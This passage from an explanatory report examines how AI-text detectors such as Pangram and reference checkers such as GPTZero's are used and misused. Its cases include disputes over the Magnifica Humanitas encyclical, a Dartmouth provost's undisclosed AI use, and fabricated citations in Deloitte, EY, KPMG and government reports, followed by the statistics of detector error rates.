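| Whether the data include aggregate consumer information | They may, if the web or acquired data do | Anyone could have said so without looking |
| The sources or owners of the datasets | In essence, the internet and outside suppliers | No specific source |

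Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion (15,000 billion) tokens. If Anthropic used a similar amount, "billions" is literally true but too vague to be useful, even if a lawyer wrote it. "10 to 20 trillion", based on accurate company records, would have been a good answer even if Claude had written it.

The missing dates are the clearest fault, because any reader can see the omission. The reference to system cards is harder to judge, because it may have been right for the models available at the time if Anthropic published the disclosure before the card for Opus 4.7.

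Other objections require knowledge of the company. In 2024, Anthropic hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, but Johnston finds no mention of scanned books in the disclosure. The disclosure also lists no audio data, although Claude has a voice mode. Johnston concedes that an outside supplier could have scanned the books and that the voice mode could run on other companies' speech software. The law also allows a "high-level summary" of the sources, so a court might accept an answer from which readers learn nothing.

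Johnston's comparison with other companies is a good reason to judge authorship and quality separately. The disclosures from OpenAI and xAI seem human-written and are similarly vague. Anthropic's is the longest and by many measures the most detailed, but someone who used Pangram to find the worst of the three might well pick it.

Johnston also suspects that Anthropic never investigated its own data before answering. Authorship matters more here, because people who write such a document by hand have to think about each question, at least briefly. But a flag doesn't show whether Anthropic investigated, since staff could have done the research and had Claude write the answers, or done no research and written the vague answers themselves.

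### Deloitte's staffing report for Wellington

In November 2025, Wellington City Council in New Zealand released a NZ$435,000 report by the consultancy Deloitte. The report said the council had 330 too many staff. In September 2026, the mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that "large chunks" of it were "written by AI". According to RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026), Little did not say how much of the report or which sections he meant.

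RNZ mentions no detector, so there is no result to assess. When a reporter asked about the remark, the mayor's office pointed to a council paper on errors in the report's data. The council was Deloitte's client, so Little may have known something about the drafting that an outsider could not. He may also have been guessing from the style.

Deloitte's quoted answer is from the week before the interview. A spokesperson said that the firm uses "AI-enabled tools where appropriate", that a human must sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions, and that Deloitte was satisfied with the report's conclusions. This neither confirms nor denies the mayor's claim, since Deloitte could have said the same whether AI had written half the report or only corrected its spelling.

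The errors are much better documented. Deloitte counted some posts twice, once as vacancies and once as the staff already in them. Some of its employment figures were three years old and came from a campaign group, the Taxpayers' Union. It assumed that any role with "project" in its title duplicated another job. It also assumed a full-time salary for every employee, regardless of hours, which overstated staff costs by NZ$21.5 million. The council paper put a more accurate surplus at 284, 14% lower than Deloitte's figure, and warned that other assumptions might be wrong too.

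A person with a spreadsheet could make every one of these errors, and an AI-text detector would miss them all because it does not check figures. The mayor did value one finding, that the council's contract management systems were a "disaster". His public statements do not rule out that AI wrote that part too.

### A papal encyclical on AI

Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, on May 25, 2026. *Magnifica Humanitas* is 42,000 words long and is about protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). A day later, Linch argued in *Claude, Author of the Humanitas* that AI had written significant parts of the encyclical.

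Linch, a blogger who regularly reads AI-generated text for work, found some lines too smooth and ran the first twenty paragraphs through Pangram. Pangram flagged 11% of the text, and paragraphs 7 and 8 looked especially suspicious. In spot checks elsewhere, most paragraphs scored zero, but some scored between 40% and 100%.

Others got higher figures. Belshaw, in *Did the Pope use AI to write about the dangers of AI?*, quotes a report that Pangram rated 46% of The Verge's 2,000-word sample as AI-written, and that another person got 62% for the first chapter. None of these figures is the AI share of the whole encyclical, which is too long for Pangram to process at once. The Verge's sample was less than 5% of the text, and the flagged part came to about 900 words. About four submissions would cover the entire document, and a tester who published all the results could not be accused of choosing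 the worst pages.

Linch also counted dashes and words. The encyclical has 133 dashes of both kinds, compared with 46 in Pope Francis's *Fratelli Tutti*, which is one and a half times as long. "Genuinely", which Claude uses often, occurs nine times, and no more than three times in any older encyclical that Linch checked. Groups of three parallel phrases were more common than in most older encyclicals, though Pope Benedict's also had many. Linch used Claude to count these groups. A copy editor could have added the dashes, and a drafter who talks to Claude every day might have picked up "genuinely" without pasting in any of Claude's text.

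To test whether Pangram mistakes papal prose for AI writing, Linch submitted the openings of the previous four encyclicals and writings by several earlier popes. Pangram rated them all 100% human. *No, Magnifica Humanitas is not AI-written*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Pangram was trained on the older encyclicals, and that nothing else could plausibly explain such consistent results. Pangram may have been trained on them, since encyclicals are easy to find online, but it can be this consistent on text it wasn't trained on. It made no mistakes on the human text in 45 scanned books that had never existed in digital form.

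Two of Linch's results avoid the problem. Pangram gave a fully human rating to the speech in which the pope presented the encyclical, and to most of the encyclical's paragraphs. Both texts were new, so the detector could not have trained on them. If solemn Church prose were enough to trigger a flag, one would expect flags throughout the encyclical instead of in patches.

The reply also argues that the Vatican has plenty of capable writers and doesn't need a chatbot. But it assumes that an encyclical has several drafters, and if just one of them used AI to write some passages, the encyclical would contain AI-generated text.

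Another possibility is that someone used AI only to translate an Italian text into English. Linch thinks this unlikely because Pangram flagged more of the Italian version than of the English one, including all the sections it had flagged in English. Linch also had three AI models translate an Italian excerpt from *Fratelli Tutti*, and Pangram rated all three translations human. However, this test used only one excerpt, and Saha and colleagues found occasional flags on machine-translated reviews. It is also uncertain whether the drafters worked in Italian. In the comments on *Claude, Author of the Humanitas*, Linch guesses that they used a mixture of Italian and English.

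Pangram's accuracy in Italian is also less certain. Linch cites a study that found very few false positives on Italian texts, but a commenter on the reply says that those texts were published before 2020, so Pangram could have trained on them.

Linch's position is milder than the title, which was a literary joke. When commenters asked what "written by AI" meant, Linch answered that people probably wrote most of the content, the arguments and the theology, and that AI did more than fix typos or help with translation. By this account, the encyclical mixes human and AI writing, and Pangram is poor at determining who contributed the ideas in such a text.

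Christopher Hale, a popular Catholic writer with some Vatican connections, called the claim "100% false" and said the first drafts were handwritten, which would not rule out AI use in later drafts. Linch wrote in the comments on *No, Magnifica Humanitas is not AI-written* that The Atlantic and the fact-checking site Snopes had asked Hale for evidence and received none. Linch had also accused Hale of using AI without disclosing it, which may bear on Hale's credibility but is not evidence of how the Vatican drafts its documents.

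Some AI involvement in the wording is fairly likely, because the detector flagged only some passages and did not flag comparable new text. Someone would need the drafts to determine how much AI was used and at what stage.

### The Dartmouth provost

On August 9, 2026, The Washington Post published a column on AI cheating by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. On August 26, the news outlet Semafor, which had run newspaper columns through Pangram, reported the result for Schnell's column. *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026), in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, quotes the result as "100% AI-written". *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026) gives it as at least 80%. Semafor may have used 80% as a cut-off, in which case both figures would be right.

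Schnell said he had used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments" and that the column was based on his own thinking. The Dartmouth then ran more of his work through Pangram and found a median AI share of 96% for his 2026 publications. Palmer reports this as 96% "across the nine professional articles", but a median of 96% means only that at least five of the nine scored 96% or more. The other four could have scored much lower.

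The student journalists also tested work that Schnell had published before ChatGPT existed, and Pangram rated it human, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026), so his ordinary style probably did not cause the flags. When he emailed the newspaper a statement about his use of AI, the reporters ran it through a detector, which rated it AI-written. Schnell then said that he had written a draft and used an AI tool for "language and clarity".

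His explanation is hard to reconcile with the scores if he meant light polishing. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram rarely labels polished text "AI", though it does so more often when the prompt gives the model more freedom. High scores on at least five articles suggest that AI had rewritten much of the text, although using the same permissive polishing prompt on each article could also have produced them.

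Dartmouth's president, Sian Beilock, appointed a committee on September 25 to investigate concerns about AI use by the provost, Santiago Schnell. Dartmouth's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) states that the committee did not use Pangram or any other AI tool to decide whether and how much Schnell had used AI. The committee had his emails and the logs of his college Claude account. Schnell handed over his college laptop but not the logs of his personal chatbot accounts, and did not make himself available for an interview when asked.

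The committee assessed only some of his 30 or more recent publications. It chose cases in which the publisher had a rule on AI, records of his AI use existed, and the published text did not adequately disclose that use. It found at least two violations.

One was a chemistry paper with Schnell as its only author. After reviewers asked for major revisions, he used Claude to substantially edit the manuscript, fix errors in code and make figures. He asked Claude to write a report as an expert reviewer. He also gave it the paper's files with the instruction "Please make the corrections to the files, and the repo" (the code repository). He had ChatGPT draft a reply and asked Claude to check it against Claude's own version.

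A detector could have flagged the edited prose, but it would not have revealed the help with code and figures or the simulated review. The journal's disclosure rules covered all of these uses. Schnell told Beilock that he had relied on author instructions from before 2025, but the committee found that the publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. On October 6, Schnell wrote to the journal that he had used ChatGPT but did not mention Claude. An author's admission can therefore be incomplete too, and the committee noticed this omission only because it had the logs.

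The second violation the committee found was Schnell's failure to disclose AI use in the newspaper column, "in clear violation of a national newspaper's stated policy". It also found that he "was not forthcoming about his AI use". Schnell resigned the day after the committee delivered its report. Beilock called the resignation "his decision" in Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026).

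Of the flags in the eight cases, this is the only one that an inquiry with access to private records has confirmed. The inquiry found that Schnell used AI to "meaningfully alter" his writing. It did not check whether AI had written 100% of the column or 96% of any other text. The flags prompted people to look for evidence, and that evidence supported a conclusion about undisclosed AI use. No detector score could have established that conclusion, since an author who discloses AI use can get the same score.

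### Authors who denied it

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, faced a misconduct case over her book *The AI Paradox*. The allegations concerned hallucinated references and other signs of AI use, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Dignum denied that the references were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed the case.

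Her explanation is possible, because a real source can look invented if its year is wrong or its entry has been merged with another. The dismissal does not mean that no AI was involved. Misconduct and AI use are separate questions, since an author can use AI without committing misconduct or invent a source without AI.

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the $13,000 Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026. Pangram flagged almost all of his winning story as AI-generated, but he says it is "entirely my work". The Week's *Pangram* (2026) presents his denial and the company's claim of one error in 24,000 as a choice of whom to believe. The error rate is not the chance that he is telling the truth, and his denial adds little because a dishonest writer would also make it. Drafts or a document history would be far more informative.

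A publication date can help show that a person wrote a flagged text. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane put excerpts from her own 2019 book into a detector, which reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one passage. The book was three years older than ChatGPT, and Shane says she wrote it herself. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, gives a likely reason for the error in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). The book may have been in a language model's training data, which misleads detectors based on perplexity. The result is weak evidence about today's Pangram or GPTZero, which work differently, but it shows that a detector can report very high confidence and be wrong.

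Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience in nonfiction, submitted a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote every word, but the sample was unpublished, so she had no publication date to point to. An outsider cannot repeat the test because the sample is not public and NPR does not name the detectors or give their scores.

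The value of agreement among several detectors depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If two detectors each flag 1% of human texts and their errors are independent, both will flag the same human text once in 10,000 times. If they are always wrong about the same texts, both will flag one in 100, and the second detector adds nothing. Callison-Burch notes that an unpublished sample would avoid the problem with Shane's book but could still be falsely flagged for its style. Frequent em dashes, groups of three and openings such as "notably" count towards an AI verdict.

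The client told NPR that she had screened the sample but chose another writer for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for her samples and believes she lost the larger job because of the flags. She told the client that the work was hers but did not pursue the matter, so nobody established who was right.

McGraw has since started avoiding em dashes and certain words, and she sometimes leaves out a comma in the hope of seeming human. If someone flags her work again, comparing it with her older writing will be less useful, because her style would probably also have changed if she had started using a chatbot.

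## Reports exposed by invented references

Sally McGraw had no way to prove that she wrote her own sample, but a writer accused of inventing a source can simply produce it. If nobody can find the source, that is evidence about the document that does not depend on a detector's training or threshold. One consultancy has lost part of its fee over invented references and others have withdrawn reports, usually without anyone establishing who wrote the prose.

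### How a reference checker works

GPTZero has sold its reference checker as Bibliography Scan, Citation Check and, most recently, Hallucination Check. Shmatko and Esau describe five stages. A citation from a Deloitte report for the Australian government can illustrate them. The citation credits Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, with a book, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (Federation Press, 2021).

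1. The software finds the citation in the document and splits it into author, title, publisher and year.
2. It decides whether it can check the citation at all. A book with an author and a title passes. "Ibid." or a private letter does not, and the software labels it "unknown".
3. It searches GPTZero's own database, outside bibliographic databases and the web, then ranks the closest results. Crawford's real book with Federation Press, *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution* (2017), would be an obvious candidate.
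4. It compares the citation with each candidate on up to six points: title, authors, publisher or journal, date, web address and DOI (a permanent identifier for publications). Here the author and publisher match, but the title and year do not.
5. Fixed rules turn the comparison into a verdict. Author and title count most, and if either fails to match, the verdict is "fake". A real author and a real publisher therefore cannot save the 2021 book. A wrong year alone would earn only "exist with minor issues".

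The fourth stage is harder than it sounds because the software has to compare what the words in the titles mean as well as count how many match. "Philosopher's Stone" in the British title of the first Harry Potter novel became "Sorcerer's Stone" in the American title of the same novel. Changing one word of *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo*, however, would give the title of a different book, or of no book.

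A person should then confirm each "fake" verdict, as GPTZero recommends. They can look in the cited volume of the journal, search the publisher's catalogue or ask the supposed author. Crawford said that Deloitte's report credited her with two books that don't exist.

### How often the checker is wrong

GPTZero has published error rates from two of its own tests. The first used 419 citations to real sources, taken from peer-reviewed papers. The checker flagged two as fake (0.5%) and found only a partial match for another 26. With so few errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

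The second test used 98 difficult citations from GPTZero's earlier investigations of government documents, consultancy reports and conference papers. At least two people had checked each one. The checker caught 49 of the 52 fakes (94%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 46 citations as fake (4%). It was much worse at fine distinctions, recognising only 5 of the 11 real sources whose citations had minor errors.

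Elsewhere GPTZero says that its checker catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations, and Fortune (2026) reports its claim to be "more than 99% accurate". Both could be true of ordinary citations, since GPTZero chose the 98 citations in the difficult set for their ability to fool a checker. But that set is probably the better guide to official reports, because consultancies often give little more than a company's name and a vague title, whereas academic citations usually include full author details, a title and a journal.

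Even with an error rate of 0.5%, the checker would wrongly flag an average of two or three footnotes as fake in a report with 522 genuine ones. If its errors were independent, there would be a 92% chance of at least one false flag. AI-text detectors have the same problem with long reports, but a person can look up two or three footnotes in an afternoon and can't tell who wrote a flagged paragraph by rereading it.

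### From a missing source to its cause

People occasionally make up sources, and they often copy references carelessly. According to Raconteur, a study in The Lancet found that fabricated references in biomedical papers became 12 times as frequent between 2023 and early 2026. They now appear in 56.9 of every 10,000 papers. Even if people invented all the fabricated references in 2023 and still invent them at the same rate, they would account for only about a twelfth of the recent ones. The human share is probably smaller still, because chatbots presumably produced some of the 2023 cases.

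That reasoning applies to sources that don't exist. It is much weaker for real sources with a wrong date or author, but checkers tend to count some of these too. GPTZero uses the term "vibe citation" for a reference that probably resulted from generative AI. The term covers invented sources and real ones with a paraphrased title or altered authors, but not spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a person could plausibly make.

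Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) describes the latest dispute, over citations that GPTZero flagged in three papers linked to the consultancy Accenture. GPTZero flagged 15 of 89 citations in a 2025 paper on agricultural policy, which Accenture's African arm produced with IE University, and 16 of 156 in two unofficial research papers that Accenture employees had posted online. Despite its headline, the article warns that the 31 citations are not all proven to be nonexistent studies, because GPTZero's examples include real publications with wrong details.

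Accenture told the Financial Times that its review of the agriculture paper had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it knew. An internal review could settle the matter, since the authors' drafts and chatbot logs would show where each reference came from, but its conclusion is hard for outsiders to assess without that evidence. Toby Murray, who helps select papers for a computer security conference, had warned in May 2026 that reviewers there were already treating minor bibliography errors as possible hallucinations. Murray pointed out that ordinary citation generators such as Google Scholar also make mistakes.

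The agriculture paper also claims that AI had improved the detection of a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1% accuracy, but according to GPTZero, the cited study was about cocoa in Africa. This error matters more than the cause of the paper's bad references, and either a person or a chatbot could have made it. Accenture said it would correct and republish the paper.

Even a reference that AI certainly invented does not prove that AI wrote the rest of the report. In November 2025, after similar findings about a health report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, Deloitte Canada told Fortune (2025) that AI had only "selectively" supported a small number of citations. That could be true. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, said that about half of one large set of academic papers with fabricated references were probably AI-generated or showed heavy AI use. The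 prose in the other half had few signs of AI that a detector could find.

### Four reports compared

Reporters and an academic exposed the first two reports in the table, and GPTZero's automated search found the last two. The counts are GPTZero's.

| Report | Published | First public challenge | Faulty references | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), US government | May 22, 2025 | NOTUS, May 29, 2025 | 9 fabricated, of 522 | Revised |
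| Welfare compliance review, Deloitte Australia | July 4, 2025 | Australian Financial Review, late August 2025 | 20 probably fabricated, of 141 | Corrected, A$98,000 refunded |
| Loyalty fraud report, EY Canada | Late 2025 | GPTZero, 2026 | 16 fabricated, of 27 | Withdrawn |
| Customer experience report, KPMG | October 28, 2025 | GPTZero, June 12, 2026 | 16 "hallucinated", 12 untraceable, of 45 | Withdrawn |

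The numbers are not comparable across rows, because GPTZero did not apply the same standard each time.

### The MAHA report

In May 2025, a presidential commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its report on the causes of chronic disease in children. A week later, the news site NOTUS revealed that some of the cited studies did not exist. GPTZero scanned the footnotes the same day. *Making America Hallucinate Again?*, by Esau, Cui and Shmatko, lists nine fabricated sources, five of which the press also reported.

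The government's corrections are the best evidence that the list was accurate. On that Thursday and Friday, the White House put out several revised versions, which replaced seven of the nine sources and kept the two credited to the insurer Cigna and the Department of Agriculture. GPTZero's list gave no press mention for two of the seven replaced sources. The commission had little reason to drop a study that its staff could produce, although replacing one is not an admission that it was invented.

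The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the problems "formatting issues", but correcting the format of a reference does not change which work it cites. One footnote had cited a 2008 article in the journal *Pediatrics* on advertising and ADHD medication. The revised version replaced it with a 2013 New York Times story that had a different author and title.

The revised versions also changed 13 references that cited real sources but had significant errors, such as the wrong authors or journal. GPTZero's checker had marked all 13 as found. At the time, the company had designed it to avoid false accusations, so a citation could get a green mark even if several details were wrong.

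One of the 13 was a study of how light from computer screens affects melatonin, a hormone involved in sleep. Its participants were college students, but the MAHA report added "and children" to the title and cited the study for a claim about children's screen time. Mariana Figueiro, the lead author, said the report mischaracterised her research. The checker found the real article and rated the claim "neutral" because the article did not support it. Esau and colleagues think an AI probably garbled the reference but concede they cannot rule out human carelessness.

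For a parent or a doctor, the melatonin study with the changed title may be a worse error than a fabricated source. Anyone who looks for a fabricated source will soon find that it doesn't exist, but the melatonin study is real, and the changed title makes it appear to support a claim about children that its researchers never tested.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte A$440,000 to review its system of automatic penalties for welfare recipients. While reading the 234-page report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed a book attributed to Crawford that he had never heard of and whose title was outside her field. He told the Australian Financial Review, whose reporters found more fabricated material, including quotations and case references.

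Rudge found the problem because he knew a colleague's work, without using a detector or a reference checker. Neither tool performs this kind of check, which works only if someone with the relevant knowledge happens to read the page in question. The first press report appeared about seven weeks after publication.

GPTZero scanned the report after the story broke. In *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*, Shmatko, Esau and Cui list 20 citations that both the checker and a human expert considered fake or could not find online, although their summary gives 19. Crawford's imaginary book on the welfare state appears six times and a speech by a "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" three times, so the list contains 13 different works. The judge's name combines those of two real people, Justice Melissa Perry and the academic Natalie Cujes.

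One of those 13, a charity's policy brief that the report describes as "copy on file with author", may well be real. A checker that searches the internet cannot distinguish a document that isn't online from one that never existed.

The checker also passed four citations that the human expert considered faulty. It had found the source for one online, in an Australian government report that analysed Deloitte's bad citations. Press coverage and official inquiries put fabricated titles on the web, where later searches may return them as apparent evidence that the sources exist. Another citation named a court case about the government's automated welfare debts but gave the reference number of an unrelated immigration case. Reporters had noticed that mistake, which appeared three times in a report on the lawfulness of automated penalties.

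The department's own review found more than 50 suspect citations, while GPTZero found about 30 with any kind of problem. Deloitte replaced the report with a version dated September 26, apologised to the department and refunded A$98,000, about 22% of the fee. It acknowledged that it had used AI but never said that AI had invented the citations. According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte stated in the new version that the changes did not affect the "findings and recommendations".

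Deloitte's statement could be true if the authors reached their conclusions from interviews and the department's records, and added the citations afterwards. In that case, the findings were not based on the citations, and readers could not have known that.

### EY Canada's report on loyalty fraud

In 2026, GPTZero set up software to find and scan public reports by large consultancies. The first report GPTZero exposed was a 44-page EY Canada study of fraud in airline and shop loyalty schemes. EY credited the study to two partners and a senior manager. According to Raconteur, GPTZero found that 16 of its 27 citations were to nonexistent sources, and that another four "may not exist online".

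The published evidence for those 16 is uneven. The EY instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* prints eight examples labelled "hallucinated". For four of them, the stated reason is that the web address returns an error, but GPTZero's own definition of a hallucinated citation excludes dead links. In one case, GPTZero acknowledges that the article "has been removed or never existed". The titles may well be invented too, but to check, someone would need to search for them in the publication's archive or see whether the Internet Archive had ever saved the page.

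Other examples are much stronger. The EY report cites a nonexistent 2022 "Loyalty Economics Report", which it attributes to the consultancy McKinsey. GPTZero traced the reference to a blog post published six months earlier on the financial technology site Financial IT. The post lists the same imaginary report in the same words.

EY's authors, or an AI tool they used, could have copied the reference from the blog. If a person copied it, the fabricated reference is evidence that the blogger used AI and that EY's research was careless, but not that EY used AI. This is a weakness in using invented references to identify AI-generated text. People can copy them from one document to the next, as they did with misprints in bibliographies before chatbots, so the author who gets caught may not be the one who used AI.

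The prose and the numbers also count against the report. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* recounts that a trade publication received a press release whose subject line called the report "72% AI-generated". A careful editor could have caught two contradictions in the report without any software. The executive summary puts the value of all loyalty points worldwide at $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of them unused, but page 10 gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would imply a total of at least $400 billion. Page 6 gives an 89% rise in fraud attacks on loyalty schemes since 2019, while page 11 gives the same figure for the single year from 2018 to 2019.

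EY Canada removed the study from its website and said it was reviewing why the study had been published, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations*. By then, more than 60 Australian newspapers had carried a Canberra Times article that referred to the study. GPTZero also found ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity repeating the study's figures to people who asked about loyalty fraud.

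### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG International's report *Total Experience* describes how companies around the world use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to serve customers. In the KPMG instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero found that only 5 of the 45 citations in *Total Experience* pointed accurately to real sources. The other 40 were not necessarily invented. GPTZero matched 28 of them to a probable real source, though they gave a wrong title, author or date, and the remaining 12 were too vague to trace.

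For example, KPMG cited "AI Underwriting Transformation Using ALLFINANZ SPARK SaaS", from the insurer Munich Re. The probable source is titled "Sun Life Philippines Goes Live with ALLFINANZ SPARK". GPTZero counts this as a hallucination because people rarely paraphrase the titles of their sources, and even more rarely do so throughout a bibliography. It suspects that an AI referencing tool compiled the list. That seems the most likely explanation, though a junior employee working from rough notes could produce something similar.

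GPTZero then checked whether the 33 traceable sources supported the claims in the report. Its two sets of verdicts can be combined:

| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exists (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| "Hallucination" (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The accuracy of a citation was almost no guide to whether its source supported the claim. Six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations led to a source that supported the claim, compared with one of the five accurate ones. These numbers are small, and one company made all the judgements. Even so, a reference checker that only confirmed that sources exist would have passed an accurate citation to an article about UBS, the Swiss bank, that does not mention the AI agents KPMG described.

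Some of the other mismatches are hard to explain as interpretation. KPMG cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway as evidence that the railway uses AI agents, which nobody could buy then. It also cited a source on the Dutch telecoms company KPN that refers to human agents, not AI agents.

The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says that the Financial Times verified the errors, and that UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed what KPMG had written about them. GPTZero had already judged the sources for all four claims inadequate. The organisations' objections are much better confirmation than a second scan would be, because the organisations know whether they use the AI systems KPMG described.

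KPMG removed the report and said it was "reviewing the circumstances surrounding its publication", according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. KPMG added that it expects staff to have a person validate content. By then, the report had been public for seven and a half months, and a Czech newspaper and several trade publications had covered it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed.

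### PwC, ENISA and South Africa

GPTZero next examined four papers that PwC Middle East had published between 2024 and 2026. The PwC instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* acknowledges that only four citations in these papers met its definition of a vibe citation. The unsupported claims are more serious. One paper says that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use a PwC system called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited pages mentions it. Another says that China has 13 million public charging points for electric cars, but the cited report gives the number as 3.58 million. The 13 million figure is close to the number of electric cars sold.

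A web address in one of the PwC papers includes "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag that ChatGPT adds to links. Like "oaicite", the tag is direct evidence that someone used the chatbot, but the linked source may still be perfectly good. PwC told the Financial Times that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A new citation will fix the claim about Citizen Pulse only if PwC can find a source for it.

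Public bodies have had the same trouble. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got 26 of 492 footnotes wrong, or about 5%. A wrong footnote doesn't always cite an invented source, since the document can be real even if the link is bad.

The South African government withdrew an AI policy in which at least 6 of the 67 citations (about 9%) were fabricated. The true number may be higher, because six invented sources are enough to discredit a policy, and a reader who finds them has little reason to check the other 61.

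### Fabricated references at academic conferences

Academic papers undergo more checking before publication than most consultancy reports. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, at least three reviewers evaluate each paper. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 fabricated references that a person had confirmed. The article gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, about 1% of those scanned. A month earlier, GPTZero had found more than 50 fabricated references in papers under review for ICLR, a similar conference, and three to five reviewers had missed each one.

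Reviewers should have noticed some of the NeurIPS examples. One reference names its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". The second could also be a placeholder that a person forgot to fill in, since it ends with a note that the link is "to be updated". Most of the others look ordinary. They list plausible authors, a real conference and page numbers, so readers have to search for the paper to find out that it doesn't exist.

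The 100 confirmed fabrications are a tiny share of all the citations in the papers. If each of the 4,841 papers had 50 references, there would be about 242,000 in total, and about 1 in 2,400 would be a confirmed fabrication. A paper with one bad reference out of 50 may still have sound experiments. One listed paper's authors replied that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference, and supplied the real article they had meant to cite.

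The objection holds for the papers' results, but the share of citations is a poor measure of how well reviewers checked the papers. A better measure is the share of papers with a fault that reviewers could have found with a search, which was about 1 in 100. The 100 citations listed are also a minimum, because Shmatko and colleagues write of hundreds of vibe citations in the accepted papers but print only confirmed ones that nobody had reported before.

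With this many references, a person also needs to confirm what the checker flags. At the 0.5% error rate from GPTZero's test on genuine citations, the checker would have wrongly flagged about 1,200 of the 242,000 references as fake. Even if the papers contained 500 fabricated references and the checker caught 94% of them, fewer than a third of the references it flagged would be fake. The low base rate weakens a reference checker just as it weakens an AI-text detector. A person can correct these errors by looking up each flagged reference, but that would take more than a thousand searches.

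### GPTZero's interest in the results

GPTZero sells the checker that produced most of these counts, and its investigations also serve as advertising. On its page about Deloitte, GPTZero calculates that the software would have saved the firm about $5,000 per citation and invites readers to contact its sales team. After the ICLR investigation, the conference began working with GPTZero to screen future submissions. The company therefore benefits from a broad definition of a hallucinated reference and from a high count. The dead links in the EY case suggest that it does not always apply its own exclusions.

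GPTZero's findings have nevertheless held up well where others have checked them. The White House replaced most of the nine sources on the MAHA list, and the Australian government found more faulty citations in Deloitte's report than GPTZero did. The Financial Times verified the findings on KPMG and also those on PwC, according to International Accounting Bulletin. GPTZero prints most of the disputed references in full, so readers can check them without trusting the software, which they can't do with a detector's score.

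The investigations are less useful for judging how common the problem is. GPTZero's software searches for consultancy reports with suspicious references, and the company writes about the ones that fail its checks. Its pages on EY, KPMG and PwC do not give the number of reports it scanned and found clean, so six bad reports could have come from a scan of ten or ten thousand.

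## Surveys that run detectors over thousands of documents

In a survey, researchers choose a collection of documents, then run a detector on all of them and count both the flagged and the unflagged ones. They want to estimate the base rate, the share of the collection that is AI-written, and don't need to know which documents those are. A detector that makes too many mistakes to judge a single document can therefore still be good enough to measure a trend.

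### Subtracting known errors

Suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5% and a false-negative rate of 10% flags 80 of 1,000 reports. Some of those flags are wrong, and the detector has missed some AI-written reports. Nobody can say which reports these are, but the error rates predict how many there should be. With the symbols from Bayes' rule for one document (b for the base rate, α for the false-positive rate and β for the false-negative rate), the flagged share f is

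f = b(1 − β) + (1 − b)α

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for b gives

b = (f − α) / (1 − α − β)

or, in words, true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate). For the 1,000 reports this is 0.075 / 0.895, or about 8.4%. The numbers add up: the detector would catch about 75 of 84 AI-written reports and wrongly flag about 5 of the other 916, which makes 80 flags.

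Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Researchers including Elazar and Antoniak (*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, 2026) have since applied it to AI text.

The answer is only as good as the error rates. The table keeps the false-negative rate at 10% and changes the false-positive rate, for a collection with many flags and one with few:

| False-positive rate | True share if 8% flagged | True share if 1% flagged |
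|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.4% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 7.9% | 0% |
| 2% | 6.8% | Below zero |
| 5% | 3.5% | Below zero |

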